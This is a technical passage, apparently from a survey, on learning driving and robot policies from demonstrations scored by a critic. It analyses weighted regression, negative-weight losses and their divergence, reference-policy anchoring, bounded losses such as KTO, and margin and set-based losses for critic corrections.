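### Few examples and noisy scores

Sharp weights also waste data. A standard way to measure this is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative. For 100 recordings of the state in the example, it is about 64 with $\beta=1$ and 21 with $\beta=5$. Sharp weights also magnify scoring errors. If the critic scores an action 0.5 too high, the action's weight grows by a factor of 1.6 with $\beta=1$ and 12 with $\beta=5$.

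The usual remedy is to cap the weights. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning entry in a garment-folding competition, limits the advantage to between $-2$ and $2$, so no example counts more than about 55 times as much as another. It also applies the weights by drawing high-advantage frames more often, instead of multiplying each frame's loss by its weight. The two methods are equivalent on average, but the first uses little computing time on frames that would barely count.

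### Two good ways round an obstacle

Squared error breaks the guarantee even with perfect scores and unlimited data. Suppose a parked car blocks the lane. The demonstrator steers 10 degrees left 40% of the time and 10 degrees right 40% of the time, and both score 1. In the remaining 20% the demonstrator heads straight for the car, brakes late, and gets a score of $-1$. A filter removes the third action. Squared error then fits the weighted mean of the other two,

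$$m(s)=\frac{\sum_a \mu(a|s)\,w(s,a)\,a}{\sum_a \mu(a|s)\,w(s,a)} = \frac{0.4\times(-10)+0.4\times 10}{0.8} = 0,$$

so the learner drives straight at the parked car, which is the one action the critic rejected. If the critic slightly preferred the left and gave the right 0.8, linear weights would move the mean only 1.1 degrees to the left.

Here the policy class is too limited, because a Gaussian has only one peak and can't represent "left or right but not straight on". Dividing the steering range into bins and predicting a probability for each would solve the problem. So would a diffusion or flow-matching policy, which generates an action by gradually transforming random noise and can therefore represent a distribution with several peaks.

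### What weighting has achieved

Wang and colleagues tested their exponentially weighted method, MARWIL, in several environments, including the car-racing simulator TORCS. Plain imitation earned a total reward of 2,710 per episode there, while MARWIL earned 5,583 with $\beta=0.25$ and 9,492 with $\beta=1$. Weights of $1+\beta A$, which can fall below zero, earned 6,396 and 7,152 respectively. But the advantages were computed from rewards logged along each drive, with a network estimating the average for each state. They can't be computed from a record of separate images and scores, so the critic's judgement would have to be about as good as those advantages.

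*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) introduced AWR, which uses the same kind of weight. According to Kozakowski and colleagues, AWR normally alternates between training and collecting new runs with the current policy, but it also works on a fixed dataset. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) applies MARWIL's weights to a model trained on many tasks at once, and argues that this weighting works better than plain imitation when the advantages are small and there are many tasks.

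Confidence weighting developed in parallel, and Wu and colleagues proposed a version for imperfect demonstrations in 2019. Other methods try to estimate the weights from the demonstrations themselves, without a critic. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) describes one that weights actions by the policy from the previous round of training, and reports that it reaches the best policy only if most of the demonstrations are optimal. This method would fail on the way out of a deliberate swerve, where most of the recorded actions are bad, which is a good reason to pay a human to score them.

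### Asking for a good action

One can also train on all the demonstrations equally and give the network the score as an extra input, instead of discarding the bad examples or giving them less weight. The network learns what the demonstrator did when the action was good and when it was bad. At run time, the score input is always set to "good".

In theory this is another form of reweighting. Let $I$ be the event that an action carries the label "good". By Bayes' rule,

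$$\mu(a|s,I) = \frac{\mu(a|s)\,p(I|s,a)}{p(I|s)},$$

which is $\mu w/Z$ with the weight $p(I|s,a)$. If "good" means a score above a threshold, the ideal policy is exactly the one that filtering would give. The practical difference is that the rejected examples still help the network learn to interpret images, and no handful of heavy examples dominates a training step.

Frans and colleagues also leave the label out of some training examples. This lets them compare the network's outputs with and without the label at run time, and exaggerate the difference to aim for even better actions without retraining. When every method used the same value function, theirs beat AWR with a diffusion policy on 14 of 17 simulated tasks, tied on one and lost on two. The margins were often small compared with the variation between runs. They note that their theory assumes true advantages and exact sampling.

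Coverage limits this method as much as the others. If the record contains only bad actions for a state, the network was trained on no example labelled "good" there, so its output is a guess based on other states.

### $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ and the robot's own trials

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, used this approach in $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. A second network predicts how many steps remain until the task succeeds, and these predictions are used to estimate each recorded action's advantage. If the advantage exceeds a task-specific threshold, the model's input includes the text "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always count as positive.

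On a laundry task, the team compared this with AWR and with PPO, a policy-gradient method, using the same data. Both alternatives completed far fewer items per hour. AWR succeeded reasonably often but was much slower. Amin and colleagues object to weighted regression in general because it discards or down-weights much of the data.

However, the best-known results depend on exploration. Compared with a version that had not yet practised the task, the full method completed more than twice as many tasks per hour on espresso-making and varied laundry, and failed about half as often. For box assembly, each of two rounds of practice added 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 in which a human could step in. For T-shirts and shorts, each round added 300 attempts with no human corrections.

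The part of the training closest to a ban on exploration gives weaker support. The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations with advantage labels, then trained further on demonstrations of the target task. It outperformed a model whose first stage had no labels. But in the further training, the team marked every action as positive because this worked slightly better. So the labels did not help with carefully collected demonstrations of a single task. Labels could matter more for a record full of deliberate swerves, which has many more bad actions to label, but Amin and colleagues did not test such a record.

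## Negative weights: training a policy to avoid a demonstrated action

Filtering drops the actions that the critic rejected, so the learner never finds out what to avoid. Beck and colleagues wanted to use that information too. They multiplied each example's squared error by its score, sign included:

$$L = \sum_i f_i\,\big(a_i - m(s_i)\big)^2,$$

where $m(s)$ is the steering angle that the network outputs for image $s$. A positive score pulls the output towards the recorded angle, a negative score pushes it away, and the size of the score sets the strength. They call this the scalar loss. It turns back into ordinary behavioural cloning if every score is 1.

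### Where the prediction settles

Suppose several records share one state, so the network has to give a single angle $x$ for all of them. Then

$$L(x)=\sum_i f_i(a_i-x)^2, \qquad L'(x)=2\Big(x\sum_i f_i-\sum_i f_i a_i\Big), \qquad L''(x)=2\sum_i f_i.$$

If the scores add up to more than zero, the loss is a parabola that opens upwards, with its minimum at $x=\sum f_i a_i/\sum f_i$. If they add up to less than zero, the parabola opens downwards, so that point is the worst prediction and the loss falls without limit on both sides of it. If they add up to exactly zero, the loss is a straight line, sloping or flat, and has no single minimum.

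Take a wheel on which $-1$ means 50 degrees left and $1$ means 50 degrees right. The record holds a good action at $0.2$ with a score of $1$ and a bad action at $-0.4$ with a score of $-0.5$. The minimum is at

$$x = \frac{1\times 0.2 + (-0.5)\times(-0.4)}{1-0.5} = 0.8.$$

The critic approved of 10 degrees right, and the network learns to steer 40 degrees right. In general, with a good action $g$ scored $1$ and a bad action $b$ scored $-w$,

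$$x = g + \frac{w}{1-w}\,(g-b).$$

With $w$ at 0.1, the prediction overshoots the good action by a ninth of the gap between the good and bad actions. At 0.5 it overshoots by the whole gap, and at 0.9 by nine times the gap. The size of the gap matters because the slope of a squared error grows with distance, so the bad action pushes the prediction away hardest when the prediction is far from it.

Now suppose the record contains two copies of the bad action, each scored $-0.6$, for a total of $-1.2$. With the good action included, the scores add up to $-0.2$, so the loss has no minimum. From any starting angle on the wheel, training moves the prediction right, past the good action, and keeps going.

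### A single bad record

Sums below zero are not unusual. During the outward part of a deliberate swerve, the only recorded action may be the bad one. Beck and colleagues give the simplest example, a single record with action $-1$ and score $-1$, when the best action is $+1$ and the learner currently outputs $-2$. If $x$ is the learner's output, the loss is $-(x+1)^2$, and gradient descent moves $x$ left, away from the best action. With a step size of 0.1, every update multiplies the distance from $-1$ by 1.2, so after 50 updates the distance has grown from 1 to about 9,000. A learner that starts at $0$ moves toward the best action at first, but it passes $+1$ after four updates and keeps going.

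Trial and error would correct this. A learner that tried actions around $-2$ would find those to the right less bad and move towards them. Once it stopped taking a bad action, that action would stop appearing in its data. But a learner limited to a fixed record trains on the same mistake on every pass, whether or not it was ever likely to make it.

The problem remains when the policy chooses from a list of actions. The loss for a rejected action is then $|f|\log\pi(a|s)$, which has no lower limit as the probability approaches zero. *RIFT* (2026) proves this for language models, and also that the slope of the loss with respect to the probability becomes infinite. In practice most networks adjust a logit for each action, a number that a softmax function converts into a probability. The slope with respect to the logit levels off at $|f|$, so training keeps lowering the logit at a moderate rate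 and never stops. It also raises the other actions' logits in proportion to the probability those actions already have. Say a learner goes left 60% of the time, straight on 30% and right 10%, and the record contains only a bad score for left. If training can adjust the three logits freely, the learner ends up almost always going straight on, even though nothing in the record favours straight on over right.

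Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, describe the same progression for Gaussian policies and for lists of actions. As the negative updates get stronger, the learner first settles beyond the point that the positive examples alone would give, then drifts, and finally has no stable resting point. They also found that a moderate overshoot can improve the reward, perhaps when the best recorded action did not go far enough. To prevent the drift, they fade out the push from actions that the learner has already moved far away from.

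### Repairs to the loss

Beck and colleagues used three safeguards. They could shrink the negative scores by a factor $\alpha$, they limited the network's output to the range of the wheel, and they tried an "exponential" loss, $|a-m|^{2f}$. They also proposed an "inverse" loss, an "absolute" loss and a smoothness penalty, but didn't test them. The table shows each loss for the two examples above, where the good action is $0.2$ and the bad one is $-0.4$. $D$ is the distance between the prediction and the bad action.

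| Loss | Term for a bad action | One bad record, $-0.5$ | Two bad records, $-0.6$ each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | $-\lvert f\rvert D^2$ | $0.80$ | No minimum |
| Scalar, $\alpha=0.1$ | $-0.1\lvert f\rvert D^2$ | $0.23$ | $0.28$ |
| Scalar, output limited to $\pm1$ | $-\lvert f\rvert D^2$ | $0.80$ | $1$ (full lock) |
| Exponential | $D^{-2\lvert f\rvert}$ | $0.65$ | $0.89$ |
| Inverse | $\lvert f\rvert D^{-2}$ | $0.64$ | $0.84$ |
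| Absolute | $-\lvert f\rvert D$ | $0.20$ | No minimum |

**Shrinking** works wherever there is something good to hold on to. The scalar loss has a minimum as long as $\alpha$ is below the ratio of the positive scores to the negative ones, which is 0.83 in the second example. But one $\alpha$ has to serve the whole record. In a state with only bad actions, no value above zero gives a minimum, and $\alpha=0$ throws the bad actions away. (Beck and colleagues replace $f$ by $\max(f,\alpha f)$ and say that $\alpha$ may exceed 1. In that case their formula scales up the good scores and leaves the bad ones alone.)

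They limited the output with a tanh function, which turns an infinite steering angle into full lock. This is little safer on a road. If the only record in a state is a bad score for steering 1 degree right, the loss is lowest at full lock to the left, 50 degrees. The tanh function is also nearly flat at its ends. At an output of 0.99 it passes on only about 2% of the gradient, so good examples that might correct the steering have little effect.

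The **exponential** and **inverse** losses are infinite at the bad action and fade to nothing far away, so a mistake can't push the learner indefinitely. Both still overshoot, and they also create a new problem by preventing the learner from crossing the bad action. In the first example, a learner that starts to the left of $-0.4$ moves toward full left lock, even though the good action is on the right. The scalar loss would have brought it across. The exponential loss can also pull harder toward a worse action than a better one. At a distance of 0.2, an example with a score of 0.5 pulls 2.5 times as hard as one with a score of 1, because raising a fraction to a higher power makes it smaller. Beck and colleagues anticipated this problem, and couldn't get the exponential loss to converge until they set $\alpha$ to 0.1. The inverse loss keeps good actions in the right order, but it is very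 steep near a mistake. When a prediction is 2.5 degrees from an action scored $-0.5$, the slope is 8,000, compared with 0.1 at the same distance from a perfect action. Without a cap on the size of each update, one such example could undo much of the training.

The **absolute** loss looks best in the first example, since the prediction equals the good action. Its gradient doesn't grow with distance, so the minimum lies among the good actions as long as the good scores outweigh the bad ones. For the same reason, it fits the median of the good actions instead of their mean, and a rare but correct action may have no effect on the prediction. When the bad scores outweigh the good ones, this loss has no minimum either.

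A **smoothness** penalty discourages different outputs in similar states, so that a state with only bad records can borrow from its neighbours. Suppose one state has a good action scored $1$, a neighbouring state has only a bad action scored $-w$, and the loss adds $\lambda(x_1-x_2)^2$ for the difference between their predictions. Working out the second derivatives shows that a minimum exists only if

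$$\lambda > \frac{w}{1-w},$$

and that no $\lambda$ is large enough once $w$ reaches 1. Smoothness in effect pools the scores of similar states, and the good ones have to win in the pool. Beck and colleagues suggest treating consecutive frames as neighbours. Consecutive frames on the way out of a swerve are all bad, however, so the pool would have to reach across to other drives, and that requires some measure of how similar two camera images are.

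### An hour of driving in a simulator

The record in their experiment came from an hour of driving in Unity, a game engine:

- 20 minutes of good driving, all scored 1.
- 20 minutes of swerving in a wave, half of it on each side of the road.
- 20 minutes of lane changes, again half on each side, in which the driver moved over, straightened out, stayed there for a while and came back.

Beck and colleagues scored the swerves and lane changes with the Backseat Driver rule. After mirroring the images, they had 17,918 for training and 3,162 for validation. They started from Inception v3, a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs, cut it about halfway through and added three layers. They then let each trained network drive and measured the time until the car crashed or had all four tyres off the road.

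At the default settings, the scalar loss beat the exponential loss and a network trained to predict the scores, but its cars stayed on the road for only about 6 seconds. Replacing every score by its sign raised this to about 30 seconds. Keeping the graded scores and raising the learning rate worked even better, so the graded scores had probably done worse only because their small size slowed training. Setting $\alpha$ to zero, which removes the bad examples, made the cars leave the road much sooner.

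The final comparison used the best learning rate for each method, with three networks trained per method and eight drives per network. Networks trained with the scalar loss stayed on the road over 1.5 times as long on average as those trained by behavioural cloning on the positive examples, and their results varied less. If the risk of leaving the road is constant, they would leave it about a third less often per minute of driving.

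The baseline is fair in one important respect, because it had already dropped the bad actions and kept the recoveries rather than cloning all the swerving. But it also ignored the grades of the good actions, which the scalar loss used, so the factor of 1.5 combines the effect of using those grades with the effect of using the bad examples. The comparisons with $\alpha=0$ during tuning are better evidence that the bad examples helped.

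Three things may explain why the loss did not diverge. A third of the record scored 1, so the other two thirds would have had to average below $-0.5$ for the total to be negative. A network that treats similar images alike also pools their scores to some extent. Finally, training lasted only about 900 updates (five passes in batches of 100), which may have been too few for a slow drift to do much damage. The loss could still have diverged in a longer run or on a record with more swerving.

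The results show signs of overshoot. At the higher learning rates, the error on the good examples began to rise while the loss was still falling. The formula for the minimum predicts this pattern for a network that steers too hard, although Beck and colleagues hoped that the network was choosing something better than the recorded actions. The time before a crash can't distinguish the two explanations, because a car that weaves from edge to edge without leaving the road scores as well as one that keeps close to the centre, which was the stated aim.

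The evidence is also limited because the team trained only three networks per method, used one simulator, and tuned the learning rate on the same measure that it reported. Still, *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) reports a similar result, although its learner practised on its own attempts. In a simulated navigation task with obstacles, good and bad feedback together worked better than either alone. The learner got stuck with only good feedback and improved slowly with only bad feedback.

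### Staying near a reference policy

In a state with only bad records, a signed loss needs something else to hold the policy in place. Abdolmaleki and colleagues use a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, an existing policy from which the learner should not stray far. They start from the reweighted policy of the previous section, the reference multiplied by each action's probability of success. Success and failure are complementary, so the same target can be written in terms of failure:

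$$\pi(a|s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,\big(1-p_{\text{bad}}(a|s)\big).$$

Fitting a policy to this target by maximum likelihood splits into two terms. The $1$ gives a term that copies the reference, and $-p_{\text{bad}}$ gives one that makes bad actions less likely. Neither term needs a good example. With good examples added, the loss is

$$L = -w_+\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\log\pi] + w_-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\log\pi] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi), \qquad w_++w_-=1,$$

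where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Abdolmaleki and colleagues state that $\beta$ must be larger than $w_-$ for stable training. Their results agree. In simulated control tasks with bad examples only ($w_-=1$), learning required a $\beta$ above 1, and with good examples only, $\beta$ hardly mattered.

A steering policy with a fixed Gaussian spread shows where the condition comes from. The KL term is then proportional to the squared distance between the learner's angle and the reference angle $m_{\text{ref}}$, so it acts like a good example with a score of $\beta$. With one bad action $b$ and no good ones, the scores add up to $\beta-1$, and the minimum is at

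$$m = m_{\text{ref}} + \frac{m_{\text{ref}}-b}{\beta-1}.$$

If the reference steers straight ahead and the bad action is at $-0.4$, the learner's action is $0.4$ with a $\beta$ of 2 and $0.1$ with a $\beta$ of 5. The learner moves away from the mistake by a limited amount in every state, including states where every demonstrated action is a mistake.

This works only if the reference is better than the mistake. If the reference is a clone of the demonstrator, and the demonstrator only ever took the bad action in this state, then $m_{\text{ref}}=b$ and the minimum is at $b$, so the anchor keeps the learner at the action the critic scored as bad.

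Something similar happens when the scored record has to serve as the reference, as it must when the demonstrator is a person whose action probabilities are unknown. The KL term then amounts to cloning all $N$ examples with a weight of $\beta/N$ each. If the rest of the objective uses only bad examples, each of the $N_{\text{bad}}$ rejected actions has a net weight of $\beta/N-1/N_{\text{bad}}$. At $\beta=N/N_{\text{bad}}$ this weight is zero, so the method simply filters out the bad examples and clones the rest. If half the actions are bad, that value of $\beta$ is 2, which is also the setting Abdolmaleki and colleagues used for bad examples only. To get more out of bad scores than filtering does, without a net negative weight, the learner needs behaviour that the critic hasn't scored.

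An offline experiment used 140,000 episodes of a robot stacking objects. A learned value function marked each step in the first 40,000 episodes as good or bad, and the reference term used all 140,000. Cloning everything earned an average reward of 24. Training only on the good steps earned 27, because the first 40,000 episodes contained few of them. Cloning everything and also pushing the policy away from bad steps earned 77, and using all three terms earned 93.

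The bad labels had a large effect, but Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they built the dataset to produce one. The labels came from logged rewards rather than a person, and the episodes came from an earlier reinforcement learning experiment, so a learner had explored to produce them. The nearest equivalent for a car would be many hours of ordinary, unscored driving as the reference, with a critic marking only the mistakes in a smaller set of swerves. But ordinary driving rarely reaches the edge of the lane, so the reference would provide little guidance in the states where the mistakes occur.

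### Good and bad demonstrations together

Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, work with how often a policy visits each state and action, the frequency $d^\pi$ used earlier to define coverage. Their method, ContraDICE, looks for a policy whose visits resemble those in good demonstrations ($d^G$) and differ from those in bad ones ($d^B$):

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathrm{KL}(d^\pi\|d^G) - w\,\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi\|d^B).$$

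Subtracting a divergence could make this objective as unruly as a negative weight. Writing out both divergences shows when it doesn't:

$$(1-w)\sum_{s,a} d^\pi\log d^\pi \;-\; \sum_{s,a} d^\pi\big(\log d^G - w\log d^B\big).$$

The second sum is linear in $d^\pi$, and $d\log d$ is convex (it curves upwards everywhere). The whole objective is therefore convex if $w\le1$, so it has no local minima that aren't global. This condition, like the one for the scalar loss, requires the good side to outweigh the bad.

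A convex objective can still overshoot. If the good actions in one state form a Gaussian around $0.2$ and the bad ones a Gaussian of equal spread around $-0.4$, then with $w=0.5$ the best distribution is a Gaussian around $0.8$, ignoring the limits that the environment puts on $d^\pi$. The scalar loss gave the same answer. ContraDICE avoids acting on such an answer when it extracts the final policy. It estimates action values from the objective, then runs behavioural cloning with exponential weights on the good and unlabelled recordings. The bad demonstrations change the weights but can't make them negative, so the training never pushes the policy beyond the recorded actions.

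Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on 18 datasets from simulated walking, hand and kitchen tasks. In the walking tasks, the learner had one expert run, ten bad runs from a random or mediocre controller, and a large unlabelled set from the same poor source with 30 expert runs mixed in. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert, ContraDICE averaged 94.1. Without the bad runs it averaged 78.8, and the best competing method averaged 56.6. In a task that involved moving an object with a simulated hand, adding the bad runs raised the score from 34.5 to 92.1. An older method adapted to use the same good, bad and unlabelled data averaged only 9.2, so access to bad demonstrations does not help by itself.

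The method does not explore during training, but it needs next states as well as scored images to estimate values. It also assumes that the labels are reliable. The team chose $w$ separately for each task, and doing so on a road would mean letting the learner drive.

Its labels also apply to whole runs, and a run that ends badly can contain plenty of good steps. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), a dissertation, argues for this reason against pushing a policy away from every step of a failed run. Its method, CHALIDE, tries to detect where a run departs from a successful strategy and pushes the policy away only there. A critic who scores each action supplies that location directly. When a run swerves off course and recovers, the critic gives low scores to the actions that leave the course and high scores to those that return to it.

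*Failing Forward* (2026) trains two action generators for a robot policy, one only on successes and the other only on failures, both by ordinary imitation. When the robot acts, the sampling procedure steers away from what the failure generator would produce. Because this push is absent from training, it can't grow without limit there, although someone still has to choose how strongly to steer.

### A bounded loss for single labels

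Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, limit the loss itself. They train language models on single texts labelled good or bad, which is the same form of data as a scored action: the prompt is the state, the response is the action and the label is the sign of the score. Let $r=\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ measure how much more likely the response has become since training began. The losses are

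$$\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\big] \;\text{ if good}, \qquad \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\big] \;\text{ if bad},$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight the two kinds of example, and $z_0$ is a baseline that estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference. Each loss stays between zero and its $\lambda$. Making a bad response less likely therefore has a limited payoff. With $\beta=1$ and $z_0=0$, the push on a bad action whose probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value is about 1/25 as strong as at the start.

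Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's influence vanishes as $r$ goes to plus or minus infinity if the gradient of $\log\pi$ stays bounded. For a Gaussian steering policy, this gradient is unbounded because it grows in proportion to the distance from the recorded angle. But the logistic factor shrinks much faster, so the example's influence still vanishes. This can also happen to good examples. If training on other images makes a correct recovery very unlikely, the loss no longer pushes the policy back toward it. Beck and colleagues had rejected importance weights over a similar problem, since the weights would remove the influence of distant good examples along with distant bad ones.

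*KTO* includes a test that amounts to trying the scalar loss on text. The test replaces $\sigma$ with a straight line, which leaves a signed log-likelihood with no lower limit. The score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 6.1. The score on school mathematics fell from 53.5 to 42.0, while the score on a test of general knowledge barely changed, from 58.6 to 57.3. An unbounded loss can ruin one ability and leave another almost intact, which is a reason to distrust any single measure, including time on the road.

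Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting the weights so that the good examples' total weight is 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. When they discarded 90% of the good texts and raised the weight on the rest, $\lambda_D$, to 13.33 to compensate, a 7-billion-parameter model still outperformed one trained with DPO, a common method that learns from pairs of better and worse texts. They add that a lower ratio may suit tasks where avoiding harm comes first. A bounded loss permits a lower ratio, whereas the scalar loss has no minimum once the bad examples outweigh the good ones.

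Ethayarajh and colleagues used a pretrained language model as their reference. It already wrote sensible text, and they could compute its probabilities exactly. A network trained only on an hour of driving, much of it deliberately bad, is a far weaker starting point. *KTO* also includes no control tasks. For graded scores, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest setting a threshold between good and bad and giving extreme scores larger weights, but they leave the design of such losses to others.

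Recent papers still differ on whether to use negative weights at all. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an option to train the policy away from recorded failures, and clips its weights. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), on robots, clips all weights to between 0 and 1, so it never trains the policy to avoid an action. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer medical questions. Weighting bad answers five times as heavily as good ones gave the highest training reward, though with large swings late in training. However, their model was learning from its own fresh answers, not from a fixed record.

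## Judging actions that nobody demonstrated

A bounded loss or a reference policy stops a learner from moving away from a rejected action without limit, but neither determines the right action. There are two ways to extend a score to actions that nobody demonstrated. The geometric approach treats the critic's feedback as the distance or direction to the right action. The statistical approach fits a model that predicts a score for every action, then takes the action with the highest prediction.

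The two-worlds argument shows that the geometric and statistical methods both have to assume something the record doesn't contain. The geometric method assumes that the critic has roughly the right action in mind. The statistical method assumes that a network can learn from other states and actions how scores depend on the action.

### A model of the critic

Beck's Human-Actor Human-Critic framework from 2020 starts with the critic's errors. Let $a^*$ be the right action and $e=|a-a^*|$ the size of the demonstrator's mistake. The critic has an action $\tilde a$ in mind, with

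$$\tilde a = a^* + k_b\,e\,u + \eta, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\eta)=k_v\,e.$$

The constant $k_b$ sets the critic's bias, $u$ is the direction of that bias, and $\eta$ is random noise whose size depends on $k_v$. The critic's correction is $c=\tilde a-a$.

Small mistakes get less noise in absolute terms, but more relative to their size. On a wheel where 1 means 50 degrees, $k_v=0.4$ gives a typical noise of 14 degrees when the demonstrator is 10 degrees off, which is more than the mistake itself, and 28 degrees when the demonstrator is 40 degrees off.

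In the directed version of the framework, the learner receives the whole correction $c$. In the undirected version it receives only the size $|c|$.

### Balls and shells

Beck's margin losses treat each record as a constraint and are zero when the learner satisfies it. With directed corrections, the constraint is a ball around the corrected action $\tilde a$ with radius $\tau|c|$, where the constant $\tau$ expresses how uncertain the critic is. Larger corrections get larger balls, so an unreliable record has no influence on a learner that is already roughly right, whereas a weighted loss would keep pulling the learner toward $\tilde a$.

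Suppose the correct action is to go straight, and the critic always errs to the right by 40% of the demonstrator's mistake. The demonstrator steers 5 degrees left in one frame and 40 degrees right in a similar one, so the critic's corrected actions are 2 and 16 degrees right. Cloning them gives their average, 9 degrees right. With $\tau=0.8$, the balls around these corrected actions have radii of 5.6 and 19.2 degrees, and they overlap from 3.2 degrees left to 7.6 degrees right. Going straight incurs no penalty, but neither does steering 7 degrees right. With $\tau=0.5$, the balls overlap only between 4 and 5.5 degrees right, which excludes going straight. Choosing $\tau$ therefore requires some idea of how biased the critic is.

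Beck's pseudocode differs from his description. It subtracts $\tau|c|$ from the squared distance, which makes the radius $\sqrt{\tau|c|}$. This fits the critic model better, because the noise also grows with the square root of the mistake. But the demonstrated action then lies inside its own ball whenever $|c|\le\tau$, which makes small corrections useless. With $\tau=0.5$, the learner could ignore every correction of up to 25 degrees.

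With undirected corrections, the constraint is a shell around the demonstrated action:

$$(1-\tau)|c| \;\le\; |a-m(s)| \;\le\; (1+\tau)|c|,$$

where $m(s)$ is the network's output. Say the demonstrator steered 5 degrees right, the critic judged this 20 degrees off, and $\tau=0.2$. The learner should be between 16 and 24 degrees from the demonstrated angle, which leaves two ranges: 21 to 29 degrees right, and 11 to 19 degrees left.

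A neighbouring record can settle which range is correct. In a nearly identical image, the demonstrator steered 10 degrees right and was 15 degrees off, which allows 22 to 28 degrees right or 2 to 8 degrees left. Only the range from 22 to 28 degrees right fits both records.

Gradient descent may still miss the correct range. If the network gives both images the same output, the sum of the two losses has a peak at 7.5 degrees right. A learner that starts to the right of the peak reaches the correct range. One that starts to the left, including one that starts by going straight, settles at 8 degrees left, where the losses from the two records push the output in opposite directions. Trying several starting points would help. With more than one control, the shell leaves many more candidates. For steering and acceleration together, the shell is a ring, and even two exact distances usually leave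 two candidate actions.

### Testing the margin losses

Beck tested these losses on an artificial problem in which the right action was the cosine of the state. States ranged from $-5$ to $5$, and the demonstrated actions were uniformly random between $-1$ and $1$. He simulated a perfect critic, a noisy one ($k_v=0.4$) and a biased one ($k_b=0.4$, always in the same direction). He trained small networks on 50, 100 or 150 records and repeated each run with five random seeds.

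The margin losses did best in both versions of the framework. The other results are less tidy:

- Cloning the demonstrated actions without using the scores produced a function unrelated to the cosine, as one would expect with random actions.
- Filtering out records with large corrections did surprisingly well, given how much data it discards.
- Weighting each record by $1/|c|$, a method derived for a noisy critic, lost to plain cloning of the corrected actions when the critic was noisy. Its best relative results came with the biased critic.
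- A network that predicted the size of the correction roughly matched comparable undirected methods but did worse than every directed one.

The test favours the margin losses because the simulated critics followed the same model that motivated those losses, and because Beck chose the settings by measuring the error against the true cosine, which is unavailable for real driving. The random actions also covered the whole range in every region of the state space, which no human driver's actions would do.

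Beck then used the hour of simulated driving from the 2019 work, but the result was inconclusive. He had no correct steering angles to compare against, so he measured how well each network matched the records with small corrections. Most of those records came from ordinary good driving, so they were a poor test of recovery. Weighting by $1/|c|$ did best on the records with small corrections but worse on the record as a whole. Beck suggested letting the networks drive in the simulator next, where drifting would be easiest to see.

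### Corrections that give only a direction

A relative correction such as "further left" gives no exact action to copy, so the usual method creates a target a small step in that direction and trains the learner to imitate it. The target soon becomes outdated. If the learner steers 10 degrees right and the correct action is 30 degrees left, the target might be 5 degrees right. Once the learner has reached 25 degrees left, training on the old target pulls it back toward 5 degrees right.

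*From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2025) replaces the target with a set of acceptable actions. Its method, CLIC, accepts any action closer to the invented target than to the original action. For a single steering angle, the set is everything to the left of 7.5 degrees right, so it still includes the learner's action when that reaches 25 degrees left. With several controls, CLIC can narrow the set to a cone around the indicated direction. For a full correction, it can use a ball around the corrected action, much like the one Beck describes. Training then moves the policy's probability into the set while keeping the new policy close to the current one.

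In four simulated manipulation tasks with a computer teacher, CLIC succeeded 93% of the time on average when it learned from directions. D-COACH, which clones invented targets, succeeded 39% of the time. (It is a different algorithm from MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH.) CLIC with balls scored zero, because a set helps only if it contains the right action, and a small ball around an invented target excludes it.

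Li and colleagues prove that repeated corrections in one state narrow the sets down to right actions under three conditions. The policy must keep some probability on the actions that remain, every set must contain a right action, and the teacher must have some chance of correcting any wrong action the policy tries. A learner that may not explore fails the third condition because it tries no actions. If the critic wanted more than 2 degrees left in one frame and less than 12 in a similar one, the right angle is between 2 and 12 degrees left. An exploring learner would try 7 degrees next and get another correction, but a learner with a fixed record can't narrow the range further unless the demonstrator happened to steer somewhere in between.

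A successor, *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), applies the same idea to diffusion policies that output several actions at a time. It puts a ball around each corrected action and scales the ball by the distance between that action and the rejected one. In the experiment, a robot had to push a T-shaped block into a U-shaped one. The table gives successes out of 40 attempts, with both methods trained on the same data.

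| Training data | Difficulty | Sets | Ordinary cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 demonstrations | Medium | 23 | 18 |
| 50 demonstrations | Hard | 0 | 0 |
| Demonstrations and 40 episodes with corrections | Medium | 39 | 35 |
| Demonstrations and 40 episodes with corrections | Hard | 35 | 23 |

The clearest gain comes from corrections that a human gave when the robot made mistakes, while a partly trained policy controlled the arm. A learner that may not explore can use only the kinds of data in the first two rows. That data included no rejected actions, so the method had to make them up to set the size of each ball, and a difference of 5 in 40 could be due to chance.

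### Predicting the score

The statistical method needs no assumption about distance. Beck and colleagues trained a second network, the feedback network, to predict the critic's score from the image and the steering angle. To drive, the method scores a list of possible angles with this network and picks the best, much as TAMER does. More bad examples at one angle only strengthen the network's prediction that the angle is bad, so they can't push the output to full lock as they can with the scalar loss. But the method learns nothing from a record in which every score is 1.

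In the simulator, where it did worse than the scalar loss, its predictions seemed to depend mostly on the image and hardly on the angle. Beck and colleagues explain that nearly every action in a bad state had a bad score, except during the split second when the driver turned back.

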